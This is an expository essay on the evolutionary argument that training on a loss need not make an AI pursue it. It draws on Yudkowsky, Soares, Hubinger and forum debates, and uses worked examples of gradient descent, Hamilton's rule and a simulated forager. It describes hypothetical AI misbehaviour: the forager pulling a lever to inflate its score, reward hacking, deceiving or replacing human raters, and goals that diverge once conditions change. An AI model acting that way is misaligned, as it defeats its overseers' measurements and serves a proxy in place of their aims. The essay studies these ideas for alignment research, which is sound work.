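# The claim that training on a loss does not make an AI represent and pursue that loss, argued from human evolution

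## The 2022 statements and the ideas they rely on

The argument from human evolution belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what their builders intend. Natural selection shaped humans according to a single measure, roughly how many copies of their genes they passed on, yet people do not go through life trying to raise that number. Developers likewise shape AI systems according to a formula that scores the systems' outputs. Proponents of the argument conclude that nobody should expect the finished system to be trying to improve its score.

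Two essays published in June 2022 made this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, posted *AGI ruin* on the forum LessWrong on 5 June (Yudkowsky, 2022). The essay is a numbered list of reasons why artificial general intelligence, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. In item 16, Yudkowsky argues that even very hard training on an exact loss function (the scoring formula) does not thereby "create an explicit internal representation of the loss function inside an AI", which the AI then keeps pursuing when its surroundings change. This wording does not separate representing the loss from pursuing it. His evidence is that humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness, which he calls the only case anyone knows about. He also thinks there are deep theoretical reasons to expect the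 same result again.

Yudkowsky is arguing against a view that he parodies at the start of that part of the list. It treats machine learning as a genie, with the loss function as a wish, roughly equivalent to an English sentence, that enough computing power will grant. Someone who believed this might train a very large network on examples of agents behaving well and expect to get a well-behaved AI. Yudkowsky writes that item 16 alone is enough to rule out every proposal for getting a perfectly aligned AI by optimising hard on a loss built from some simple concept.

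Ten days later, Nate Soares, who is now MIRI's president, published *A central AI alignment problem*. He begins the story with apes, who ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of genetic fitness, because they were unable to reason about it. Humans gained that ability but kept the same motives. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food and told them to calculate their fitness instead. In a footnote, Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but are not similarly eager to rewire their brains so that they eat only as much as reproduction requires.

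Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its systems in many games and simulations. The systems follow objectives that the operators describe in English, let certain characters remove them from the game, and answer moral questions as well as any others. The company decides that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training, but its good behaviour does not extend as far. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn", and LessWrong's *Sharp Left Turn* page, which lists his post under 15 June 2022, now uses the phrase for a general scenario. He thinks good answers to moral questions are little evidence against such a turn. He points out that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but says this is little reason to think that a chimpanzee with an improved mind would be more willing to give up its hunger than a squirrel with an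 improved mind.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, describes Soares's post as an elaboration of something already in Yudkowsky's list. But item 16 of that list concerns what training puts inside a system, while Soares mostly discusses what happens to good behaviour as the system becomes more capable. Neither author offers a full proof or claims to. Yudkowsky calls his items "individual rants", and Soares says at one point that he is summarising his view instead of arguing for it. Testing the argument requires breaking it into parts, which takes some concepts from computing and biology.

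### Loss functions and gradient descent

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of lecture notes for students with little background, starts with the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, which the network has to turn into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. The loss function compares the network's answers on the training pictures with the right answers and returns one number, which is high when the answers are bad.

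Gradient descent is the method that brings this number down. Hanada likens it to looking for the lowest point of a landscape in complete darkness: put a ball on the ground, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. In symbols, each parameter θ changes at every step to

θ − ε · ∂J/∂θ

where J is the loss, ∂J/∂θ is its slope (how fast the loss rises as θ rises) and ε is a small number, the learning rate.

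Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and predicts y as θ times x. It is trained on one example, x = 2 and y = 6, and its loss is half the squared error, J = ½(6 − 2θ)². If θ starts at 1, the model predicts 2, so the error is 4 and the loss is 8. The slope of the loss is −2 × 4 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ moves to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, which raises the prediction to 3.6 and lowers the loss to 2.88. The next step takes θ to 2.28 and the loss to about 1.04. Each further step removes 40 per cent of the remaining error, so θ approaches 3.

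In this toy case, training leaves behind, in effect, only the number 3. The trained model contains no trace of the formula for J, which is in the training program. A network with billions of parameters could hold much more, possibly including a description of its own loss, but the update rule does not put one there. It only moves each parameter in the direction that would have lowered the loss on the current examples.

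This means a network can score well for the wrong reason. Hanada supposes that several of the dog pictures show huskies in snow. Parameters that in effect implement the rule "snow means dog" would do well on those pictures, and gradient descent may settle on them for a time. Snow is then a proxy, because it appeared with the right answer in the training pictures and the network relies on it instead of the dog.

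In reinforcement learning, the system acts, for instance in a game, and receives a score for the results, called the reward. Training increases the reward, rather than decreasing it as with a loss. This difference does not matter for the argument from evolution, where the reward has the same role as the loss.

### Natural selection and inclusive genetic fitness

Natural selection occurs when members of a species differ, some of the differences are inherited, and some of the inherited differences affect how many young survive. Variants that lead to more surviving copies of themselves become more common in the next generation. Over many generations, this process built eyes, livers, hunger and sexual desire. Saying that selection "optimised" an organism is shorthand for this accumulation of variants, since no person or program computes a score for the organism or adjusts it afterwards.

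Inclusive genetic fitness (from here on "fitness") is an organism's effect on the number of gene copies passed on, both through its own offspring and through its relatives, with each relative weighted by relatedness. The weight, r, is one half for a full sibling, one quarter for a niece or nephew and one eighth for a first cousin. Relatives are included because they carry copies of the same genes, so a gene can spread by making its bearer help them. A count of offspring alone would miss this effect in animals such as worker honey bees, which leave reproduction to their mother. Darwin saw these workers as a difficulty for his theory and answered that selection can act on a family as well as on an individual. W. D. Hamilton gave the idea its mathematical form in 1964.

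Hamilton's rule says when a gene for helping should become more common:

rB > C

B is the reproductive benefit to the relative, and C is the reproductive cost to the helper. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own to help a full sister raise three chicks that would otherwise have died. Then C is 1, B is 3 and r is one half, so rB is 1.5. This is greater than C, so a gene for this behaviour should spread. If the bird does the same for a first cousin, rB is only 0.375 and the gene should die out. The cousin would have to gain more than eight chicks for the gene to spread. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had made the same calculation in a joke, offering to lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins.

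Some animals follow Hamilton's rule surprisingly closely. A study of wild red squirrels in the Yukon found that females took in related orphans whenever rB was greater than C, and never when it was smaller. The squirrels probably don't calculate this. Selection can give an animal habits and feelings that produce roughly the right behaviour in the conditions where they evolved, without giving it any notion of fitness.

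### Outer and inner optimisation

Item 16 uses vocabulary similar to that of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a paper MIRI supported. The paper distinguishes what a system is optimised *to do* from what, if anything, it optimises *for*. A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in a bottle, but it does not optimise for anything itself. Its designer did the optimising by searching through possible shapes for one that would work.

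Outer optimisation is a process that shapes a system from outside. Gradient descent is an example, and so, loosely, is natural selection. Inner optimisation is search or planning that the shaped system itself carries out towards a goal, as a chess player does when comparing possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model that does this a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below". They stress that whether a model is a mesa-optimizer depends on how it works internally and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone.

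Inner alignment means that a trained system pursues the goal it was scored on in training. The same paper uses "outer alignment" for the separate matter of whether the builders chose the right thing to score. Even if a loss function captured the builders' wishes perfectly, the trained system might still pursue something else.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that shaped a system and those in which it now acts. It matters because two different goals can produce identical behaviour until conditions change. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to find the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

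"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) also uses evolution as an example. It treats selection as the outer process and the human brain as an inner optimiser with goals of its own, and gives the decision not to have children as a possible case of those goals differing from what selection favours. It says most organisms, such as plants, follow heuristics that selection has fixed and are not trying to achieve anything. Unlike the 2022 essays, it includes a caution. A footnote says the analogy probably won't stand up to intense scrutiny, and offers it as an evocative illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a thing can happen.

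### The argument in numbered form

With these terms in place, the argument comes to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Natural selection optimised humans, hard and for a long time, for one exact objective: inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness.
3. Training an AI on a loss function is like natural selection in the respects that matter.
4. Therefore nobody should expect a trained AI to pursue its loss.

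Premise 2 is stronger in Soares's version than it looks in the list, because humans can understand the idea of fitness, and the people who understand it best still eat for pleasure. An ape's failure to pursue fitness proves little, since an ape cannot form the idea. In item 15 of his list, Yudkowsky adds that human behaviour still matched what fitness favoured when farming arrived, which by his rough figures was some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human expansion. The two diverged later, during a burst of technological change that included contraception and was very fast by the standards of natural selection. If that is right, an observer could have watched humans for most of their history and seen nothing wrong.

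Premise 3 gets the least support in the two essays. Soares does allow for one difference, which is that people can foresee trouble and adjust their training methods, and this gives them a better chance than natural selection had. He does not think current proposals make enough use of this advantage.

If premise 3 is sound, one counterexample, human evolution, is enough to refute the claim that sufficient training on a loss *always* yields an AI that pursues it. Yudkowsky thinks the proposals he wants to dismiss assume this claim. A forecast about AI systems needs more support, because one case cannot show how often something happens. The forecast therefore relies on the similarity between evolution and AI training, or on theoretical reasons unrelated to humans. The argument also leaves open what, if anything, an AI that does not pursue its loss would pursue. It might pursue a proxy for the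 loss, something its builders would welcome, or nothing that could be called a goal.

### Later uses

Yudkowsky and Soares later used the argument in their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares repeated it in a Clearer Thinking interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). The interview's main example is food. A liking for sweet and fatty things led people to eat reasonably well in ancestral conditions, but it led them to Oreos and Doritos once they could manufacture whatever they liked.

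Soares also argues, more explicitly than the 2022 essay did, that early humans' success at reproducing is not evidence of whether they cared about reproduction itself or about other things that happened to result in it. Both theories predict that early humans would have many children and that the cleverer ones would have more. Similarly, he thinks that helpful behaviour in training doesn't show whether an AI cares about being helpful or about other things that happen to result in helpful behaviour. He looks instead to odd cases where behaviour departs from what the developers asked for, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions. He grants that natural selection and gradient descent are different processes and claims only that both are a sort of hill climbing.

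The argument also appears in university teaching. Hanada tells physics and mathematics students that nothing guarantees a match between a trained model's own objective and the loss, because the two need to agree only on the training data. Hanada's "famous example" is humans, with contraception and the taste for sugar as the evidence. In this version, evolution optimised humans for leaving more offspring, whereas Hubinger and colleagues spoke of the frequency of a person's gene variants in the population, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote of inclusive fitness. These quantities can differ. If a woman has no children but helps her sister raise three more than the sister otherwise could, she has left no offspring, but her inclusive fitness, which is Hamilton's measure, is higher than if she had raised one child of her own.

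## What the claim asserts: representing a loss and pursuing it

In item 16, Yudkowsky denies that training on a loss makes an AI both represent that loss internally and keep pursuing it in new surroundings. His denial holds if either part fails, so it would be true of an AI that never represented its loss, one that represented its loss but did not act on it, and one that pursued its loss faithfully until conditions changed. A researcher examining the internals of these three systems would find large differences between them.

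### Representing and pursuing

An internal representation is a state inside a system that carries information about something and that the system uses. A system pursues something when it chooses actions because it expects them to bring that thing about. Pursuing something in this sense requires some representation of it, but a system can represent something without pursuing it. A system can also reliably produce a result without representing or pursuing it.

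Bacteria neither represent fitness nor pursue it. Many swimming bacteria steer by comparing the amount of sugar around them now with the amount a few seconds ago, and they turn less often while it is rising. A chemical state inside the cell represents this recent change in sugar, but nothing in the cell represents the number of gene copies it will leave. The bacterium also swims towards a substance that fits the same receptors but is useless as food.

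A biologist who uses contraception represents fitness without pursuing it. She can state Hamilton's rule and apply it correctly to squirrels, but she uses this knowledge to explain and predict animal behavior, and it plays no part in her decision about how many children to have. A language model could be in the same position. It may be able to write out the formula for its own training loss because textbooks print it, but this would not show that it chooses its words to lower the loss.

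An organism can also behave as if it were maximising fitness without having any concept of fitness. The Yukon squirrels come close to this, because a biologist could predict which orphans they take in by pretending that they compare rB with C. The squirrels differ from the bacterium only in how closely their behaviour follows fitness across situations.

Language models are usually trained on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training lowers the average loss. A commenter on the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* thinks the model learns rules of thumb that result in good predictions, and does not think it reasons about cross-entropy. In the commenter's view, some systems trained by reinforcement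 learning "maximise reward" only in this sense.

The remaining case is a person who both represents fitness and pursues it, such as a man who has studied some genetics and donates to every sperm bank that will take him because he wants as many descendants as possible. Even he may be pursuing something slightly different from fitness. If he counts only his own children, he won't make some of the sacrifices for relatives that Hamilton's rule favours.

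How exact a representation must be is open to dispute. In the comments on his forum post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), which counts human evolution as a success for alignment, Jacob Cannell argues that creatures do explicitly desire reproductive fitness, as far as their abilities allow. He gives the example of an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin, and thinks it pedantic to demand that such a man have the modern biological concept. He is right that a representation does not need technical vocabulary, since a chess program can represent checkmate without the word. But the Sumerian might have wanted his grandchildren to prosper without wanting more copies of his genes. To tell, one would have to know what he would have done when these two aims required different actions.

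A system that does not pursue its loss may still pursue another goal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) describes a learned goal as a set of internal representations of outcomes that the agent favours or disfavours. The paper assumes that training produces such a goal, but allows that the agent may not learn to optimise its training reward. Such an agent could search and plan very capably for outcomes that do not include the reward.

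### Three things called "the loss"

People who ask whether an AI pursues its loss, or its reward, may mean the quantity that the designers care about, the formula they wrote to stand for it, or the number that the training program records. Suppose a company trains an AI to manage its business and bases the reward on its share price. The directors want the company to prosper. The formula takes the share price as its input. The recorded score is a number in a computer's memory, which a sufficiently capable system might change without affecting the share price.

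The share price example comes from the comments on Cannell's post. One commenter made several numbered claims about whether a model trained on a reward function X would "explicitly desire X". When another reader objected that an AI desiring X might be a horrible outcome, the first commenter conceded that X had never been properly defined and could mean a high share price, a high output from the reward function, or several other things.

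In a few cases the formula captures the designers' wishes completely. The same commenter mentions AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Its programmers wanted it only to win, and its reward depends only on whether it wins. Cannell replies that games are unusual and that for robots or self-driving cars, much of the difficulty is finding the right reward function.

The three meanings differ when developers train a model on human ratings. Developers who want helpful and truthful answers often ask people to rate a model's answers and then compute a reward from the ratings. In item 20 of his list, Yudkowsky points out that raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learned to satisfy them perfectly would also learn to exploit those errors. He adds in item 18 that deceiving or replacing the raters is another way to get a high reward. He therefore does not regard pursuit of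 the reward signal as success, and says that a powerful AI would kill its operators even if it were perfectly aligned with that signal.

*Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, presents the same ambiguity as a problem for the trained system. During training, the immediate source of the reward and the ultimate source, which people care about, occur together, so the system may have no evidence of which one matters. If it concludes that the immediate source is what matters, it may take control of that source, which researchers call reward hacking or wireheading.

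Yudkowsky shifts between meanings in item 16. He begins with the formula, which he calls the "exact loss function", and ends by attacking proposals that expect perfect inner alignment on the simple concept from which someone calculated the formula. The shift matters little if the formula matches the concept exactly, as he supposes for the sake of argument. It matters more for the comparison with evolution. Natural selection doesn't record a fitness score, so humans never had one to seek or tamper with. Their failure to pursue fitness therefore gives little direct evidence about whether an AI would seek its recorded score.

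### A forager trained on calories

Several inner goals can fit the same training. For example, a programmer trains a simulated forager in a world with 100 sweet foods, which contain 300 calories each, and bland roots, which contain 100 calories each. On each of 100 days, the forager finds one root and one sweet food it has not seen before, and it can eat only one of them. A counter adds up the calories it eats. The loss is the most calories the forager could have eaten minus the counter's total.

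Training might leave the forager with any of these programs:

- Eat sweet things.
- Estimate the calories in each food and eat the food with more.
- Do whatever will make the recorded score highest.

In the training world, all of them choose the sweet food every day. Each collects 100 × 300 = 30,000 calories, the maximum possible, so each has a loss of zero. The programmer cannot tell them apart from their loss or from what they eat, and a training method that uses only the loss cannot favour one over another.

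Now suppose that 30 of the sweet foods lose all their calories but taste the same. The forager that eats sweet things still eats all 100 and gets 70 × 300 = 21,000 calories. If its estimates are right, the forager that estimates calories eats the 70 rich foods and a root on each of the other 30 days. It gets 21,000 + 30 × 100 = 24,000 calories, the highest total possible.

The score-maximising forager makes the same choices as the calorie estimator if the counter measures calories correctly and the forager cannot interfere with it. But suppose the new world also contains a lever that adds 1,000 to the counter and takes a whole day to pull. The forager then pulls the lever every day, records a score of 100,000 and eats nothing.

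| Program | Calories in training | Calories after the change | Recorded score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat sweet things | 30,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Estimate calories and maximise them | 30,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Maximise the recorded score, no lever | 30,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Maximise the recorded score, with the lever | 30,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

The counter could also be wrong. If the programmer had fitted a sweetness sensor instead of a calorie meter, nobody would have noticed in training. After the change, the score-maximising forager would eat every sweet food and record 30,000 while taking in 21,000 calories. It would be pursuing its score perfectly, but the programmer would have written the wrong formula. That is a failure of outer alignment, whereas the sweet-eating forager is a failure of inner alignment. Both foragers would eat the same meals, so someone who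 watched only the meals could not tell which failure had occurred.

Mistaken beliefs complicate the test. The calorie-estimating forager learned to estimate in a world where sweetness was a perfect guide to calories, so it may well estimate by taste. In that case it eats the 30 empty foods in the first round and gets 21,000 calories, just like the forager that cares only for sweetness. Their behavior differs once both learn what the foods contain. If they are told before a second round of 100 days, the calorie estimator switches to roots and gets 24,000 calories, while the sweet-eater carries on as before because it still cares only for sweetness. Similarly, the biologist who uses contraception knows that it prevents reproduction and uses it anyway.

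Yudkowsky generalises this difference between beliefs and goals in item 21. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training can correct. But a goal that agrees with the loss on every training case produces no errors to correct, even if it differs greatly from the loss in other cases.

More varied training would help. Suppose the programmer had made 5 of the 100 sweet foods calorie-free from the start. The best possible total would then have been 95 × 300 + 5 × 100 = 29,000, and the sweet-eater would have collected 28,500, leaving a loss of 500 for training to correct. But the result might have been a forager that eats everything sweet except those 5 foods, which also reaches a loss of zero. If the number of empty foods later rises to 30, including the original 5, this forager avoids 5 of them and eats the other 25. It gets 21,000 + 500 = 21,500 calories, which is 2,500 less than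 the best possible total of 24,000. Training that continued after the change could correct this loss too, but item 16 concerns what the system does before any such correction.

Because the programs have equal training loss, the loss does not determine which inner goal the forager learns. The forager might have ended up with any of the programs, and the example does not show that the sweet-eating one is the most likely. Which program is most likely depends on factors other than the loss, such as which is simplest to build from the network's starting point and which one training reaches first.

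### How strong the claim is

"Training does not make an AI pursue its loss" can mean that training does not guarantee this result, does not produce it by default, or cannot produce it. These versions need different evidence. One counterexample is enough to show that training does not guarantee the result, and one system that pursued its loss would disprove the claim that training cannot produce it. "By default" means that developers use ordinary methods and take no special precautions. Supporting a claim about what usually happens under those conditions requires many cases or a theory of what training tends to find.

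The numbered claims in the comments on Cannell's post cover the two extremes. Claim 1 is that a model trained on reward function X will not *necessarily* explicitly desire X. The commenter expects everyone to agree with it and points out that most people who know about inclusive fitness, and know that donating eggs or sperm would raise theirs, still do not donate. A comment on *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* states the same claim in nearly the same words and calls it obviously true. The claim is slightly more controversial than that, since Cannell disputes the human example, though he does so by reading "explicitly desire" generously. The forager example supports Claim 1 without relying on humans.

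Claim 2 is that the trained model *cannot possibly* desire X. The commenter thinks that almost everyone rejects this claim and that evolution provides a counterexample, because someone in the world almost certainly understands inclusive fitness and wants to maximise it.

Claim 3 concerns results, so it is not the middle version. It leaves a blank for the probability that a model will "catastrophically fail to achieve X at all" if nobody makes a particular effort to align it. The sweet-eating forager does not pursue calories but still collects 21,000 of them, so it does not fail catastrophically. The commenter guesses that Soares would put the probability for advanced AI at upwards of 90 per cent, but will not name a figure without knowing more about the learning algorithm. For the algorithms the commenter expects, the figure is perhaps 50 per cent. The commenter does not think human evolution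 resembles those algorithms closely enough to be useful evidence.

Soares had asked for a similar separation in October 2022, after readers objected to his statement that humans do not maximise their fitness. He wanted people to stop running three claims together:

- Humans are not literally optimising for inclusive genetic fitness, and they regularly trade it off against other things they value. He hoped that this was uncontroversial, and he defended it with thought experiments about what people would refuse to give up.
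- If an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He believed this too but saw more room for argument about partly shared values.
- AIs will not by default leave humanity a significant share of the universe out of niceness. He regarded this as a separate subject.

Because Soares separates the two claims, he can accept that people love their children without giving up the first. But the first claim cannot establish the second, because someone can agree that humans trade fitness off against other things and still think that an AI with partly good values would do a great deal of good. None of the three addresses how often training produces a system that pursues its loss.

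A person can also care about something without maximising it. An investor who refuses to buy tobacco shares is not maximising her return, but she still cares about it. Many people similarly care about having children without trying to have as many as possible.

Kaj Sotala describes a similar confusion in the argument from evolution. Replying to a comment on his post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* (2023), he writes that people often conflate two slightly different readings of the standard argument. He does not object to the weaker reading and says his post was not really aimed at it.

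The text of item 16 rules out the strongest version of the claim. In the preamble to the list, Yudkowsky writes that "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future of the simple methods that really work, and thinks people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He complains that nobody has the textbook and that the first serious attempt has to succeed.

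Of the other two versions, his wording is closer to the claim about defaults. By using "thereby" in the opening sentence, he denies only that training is enough by itself. He then makes the stronger, unqualified claim that outer optimisation on even a very simple and exact loss doesn't produce inner optimisation in the same direction. He expects the human result to happen again because a real search with limited resources stops at the first solutions that score well, which he holds are not inner-aligned. In the forager's world, this amounts to predicting that training will find "eat sweet things" before it finds "estimate calories and maximise them".

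He needs only the weakest version of the claim, that training doesn't guarantee inner alignment, to argue against proposals that simply assume it. The prediction about which solutions come first is a claim about how gradient descent searches, and item 16 contains no measurements of this.

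## Whether natural selection has one exact objective

Yudkowsky's evidence in item 16 is human evolution, which he describes as training on "a very exact, very simple loss function". The exactness and simplicity matter because, if even such an objective failed to become a human goal, AI developers cannot expect to instill a goal just by writing a cleaner formula. But if natural selection never had an exact and simple objective, the human case is weaker evidence about AIs trained on one.

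Programmers write down a network's loss function, which returns a number for any input, including inputs that weren't in the training data. Nobody wrote such a formula for natural selection, and biologists define fitness to describe what selection does. The premise that selection has one exact objective therefore depends on whether one definition of fitness fits every case.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

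Kaj Sotala regards the premise as loose shorthand. In his 2023 post on fitness, alternatively titled *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, he argues that selection favours particular traits, such as thick fur in a cold climate, and that the favoured traits change when conditions do. On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time and is not selection's target.

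To show this, Sotala imagines breeding moths because he likes light-coloured ones. In his example, one gene controls colour and has two variants, B1 for light and B2 for dark. Each moth has two copies of the gene, and B1 makes up 0.6 of all copies and B2 0.4. Of 100 moths, 36 have two B1s, 48 have one of each and 16 have two B2s. Sotala breeds every moth that looks light enough: all 36 with two B1s, 36 of the 48 mixed ones and 8 of the 16 with two B2s. Each of these 80 moths contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each carrying one copy of the gene.

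| Variant | Copies among the 100 moths | Copies in the eggs and sperm | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 (light) | 72 + 48 = 120 | 3,600 + 1,800 = 5,400 | 5,400 / 120 = 45 |
| B2 (dark) | 48 + 32 = 80 | 1,800 + 800 = 2,600 | 2,600 / 80 = 32.5 |

B1's share rises from 0.6 to 5,400 / 8,000, or 0.675. Sotala thinks it would be odd to say that he was optimising the moths for fitness. He was selecting for lightness, and the two fitness values measure the advantage he gave it.

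Suppose his taste then changes. In the next generation he breeds all the B2 moths, three quarters of the mixed ones and half of the B1 moths. If the moths paired at random, B1's fitness falls to about 29 and B2's rises to about 42. The formula for fitness is the same, but it now ranks the variants in the opposite order. Similarly, dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, because birds found them harder to see, and light ones returned when the air became cleaner.

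A similar view appears in older academic work. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) discusses four definitions of fitness and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. According to the paper, this is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

Sotala adds that whatever gets selected has the highest fitness by definition. This holds for his moths because his calculation leaves out luck. But many biologists define fitness as the expected number of offspring for an organism with certain traits. If lightning kills one of two identical moths, the two still had equal fitness. Under this definition, a fitter variant can die out by bad luck, so the claim that "selection favours the fitter variant" could be false in a particular case.

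Sotala's example of bacteria involves a more thorough reversal. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their competitors, along with an antidote that protects them from it. Both cost energy. Suppose a bacterium that makes neither leaves 10 descendants, that the toxin costs 2 of these and the antidote 1, and that living among toxin-makers without the antidote costs 5. The cycle then runs as follows:

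1. In a population of toxin-makers, each leaves 7 descendants. A mutant that makes only the antidote leaves 9, so its kind takes over.
2. Now nobody makes the toxin, and the antidote is a waste. A mutant that makes neither leaves 10, and its kind takes over.
3. Now nobody has a defence. A toxin-maker leaves 7 descendants, while the neighbours it poisons leave 5, so toxin-makers return.

Selection favours making the toxin at one stage and opposes it at another. The average number of descendants goes from 7 to 9 to 10 and then back to 7, so selection doesn't steadily raise that either. Sotala contrasts this with training a network to classify pictures, where the developers use the same criterion throughout. He concludes that, if the analogy with evolution holds at all, AIs should be more likely than humans to do what their training selected for.

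### One long conditional strategy

Several people who replied to Sotala accepted most of his biology but rejected his conclusion. One considered a species that moves from a cold place to a warm one. Selection first favours long fur and then short fur, but throughout it also favours the rule "grow long fur in the cold and short fur otherwise", which some animals have evolved. In principle, someone could write out fitness as one enormous rule of this kind, with a clause for every environment, and selection would always favour that rule.

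No animal follows the whole rule, and this commenter's explanation is that the brain needed to do so would be too great a burden. A dragonfly's brain is too small to represent fitness, and a bigger one would leave it unable to live as a dragonfly. The commenter also argues that a breeder who took natural selection's place and deliberately selected for fitness itself could have done no better. Selecting for fitness always means favouring whatever produces fit behaviour in the conditions so far, and the simplest mechanism that does this tends to win. The commenter expects the same of an AI trained on human values, and so does not share Sotala's optimism.

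The rewriting trick is weak because it works for any sequence of pressures. Even a breeder who tossed a coin each year to choose between light and dark moths would be selecting for one long rule, "be light in the first year, dark in the second" and so on. Another commenter, leogao, gives a reason to treat nature differently. A breeder's light moths survive because he prefers their colour, whereas in the wild a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction therefore describe the target better than any list of colours, though leogao grants that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy.

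leogao also compares the changing traits to tactics in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Early in training, a tactic may earn rewards because it beats weak opponents, and later it may earn nothing because every opponent has learned to defend against it. The reward still depends on winning.

Sotala replies that the bacteria are a different case. He compares them to a version of AlphaGo that is rewarded for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing until it loses consistently, and then for winning again. He also argues that AlphaGo's rewards push its whole "mind" towards one result, a winning board, whereas human evolution produced many motives, some closely tied to having offspring and others, such as wanting to make great art, only distantly. leogao suspects that AlphaGo is also a collection of separate drives for different situations in Go. Sotala agrees that it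 may be, but thinks training still pushes them all in one direction.

The bacteria seem to fit leogao's comparison better. Making a toxin is a way of outgrowing competitors, so it corresponds to a tactic rather than to winning. At every stage of the cycle, the bacteria that spread are those that leave more descendants than their neighbours. Sotala's point about motives is harder to answer, because a hunter-gatherer's desires are also tactics in this sense, and selection could favour a desire in one place and oppose it in another.

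Another reply is that machine learning may be less steady than Sotala assumes. Developers usually train a network on small batches of examples, and each step lowers the loss on the current batch. Someone who considers only the traits selection favours at the moment should, by the same standard, consider only the loss on the current batch. The comparison is partly fair, but developers also have a formula for calculating the loss over the whole training set.

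Sotala and leogao disagree less than they seem to. Sotala accepts a weaker version of the evolutionary argument, that behaviour can persist after it stops having the effects for which selection favoured it. He objects to a stronger version, that humans now do things entirely divorced from what selection favoured and that we should expect an AI to depart just as far from its training. He thinks the stronger version requires selection to have had a single objective, because otherwise the lack of one would explain human behaviour just as well. leogao regards the weaker version as the whole argument and says it works whether the process has one goal, several goals or changing ones.

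### Totals and relative frequency

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell accepts that natural selection has an objective and argues that humans have met it spectacularly. He takes the objective to be roughly the number of copies of a species' genes, and scores humans at more than 10,000, compared with 1 for a typical great ape species. He also argues that if intelligence tended to turn species away from reproduction, there should be remains of clever species that died out for this reason, and he knows of none. This is weak evidence because, as a commenter points out, very few species may ever have become clever enough.

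The commenter TekhneMakre answered that selection promotes genes that increase their *relative frequency*, or share of the gene pool, rather than genes that produce high totals. The example given uses two imaginary genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but each copy makes everyone in the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B reverses both effects.

Suppose that an organism in a population without gene A leaves 1 surviving offspring on average. Let f be the share of organisms that carry A, and suppose that

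- a non-carrier leaves 1 − 0.5f offspring;
- a carrier leaves 1.1 × (1 − 0.5f) offspring.

When a tenth of the population carries A, non-carriers leave 0.95 offspring each and carriers 1.045. The harm that A does to everyone reduces both numbers by the same proportion, so carriers always leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers. If offspring inherit the gene from a single parent, A goes from a tenth of the population to half of it in about 23 generations and continues to spread. Once everyone carries it, each organism leaves 0.55 offspring, and the population nearly halves every generation.

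Suppose that non-carriers of gene B leave 1 + 0.5f offspring and carriers leave 0.9 times as many. A population in which everyone carried B would grow by 35 per cent per generation. But B disappears, because carriers always leave fewer offspring than non-carriers. By Cannell's measure, selection should have kept B and removed A.

Sotala's post gives a natural example that resembles gene A. Some bushes in a population evolve trunks, shade their neighbours and take their water and nutrients. Trees replace the bushes, but they then shade one another and spend so much energy on wood that each produces less fruit than a bush did.

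TekhneMakre adds that selection is closer to favouring larger totals while a species has room to expand, but that the species soon fills the available space, after which one gene's gain is another's loss. *Does natural selection, in general, really go by inclusive relative reproductive fitness?* argues that relative fitness is the target in sexually reproducing species, where genes compete within a species whose growth rate is taken as given, and that biologists have wrongly extended it to natural selection in general. But TekhneMakre's example depends on carriers and non-carriers suffering equally from A, not on sexual reproduction. If carriers lived apart and harmed only each other, A's advantage would vanish.

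This is close to one of Cannell's replies. He argues that selection also acts on larger units, so that a group ruined by gene A may lose its territory to a group without it. He mentions the defences that organisms have evolved against transposons, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves within a genome. TekhneMakre accepts that selection between groups exists but thinks it contributed very little to the design of humans. There is good reason to think so, because a species goes extinct only once, while its members may compete with one another for many thousands of generations.

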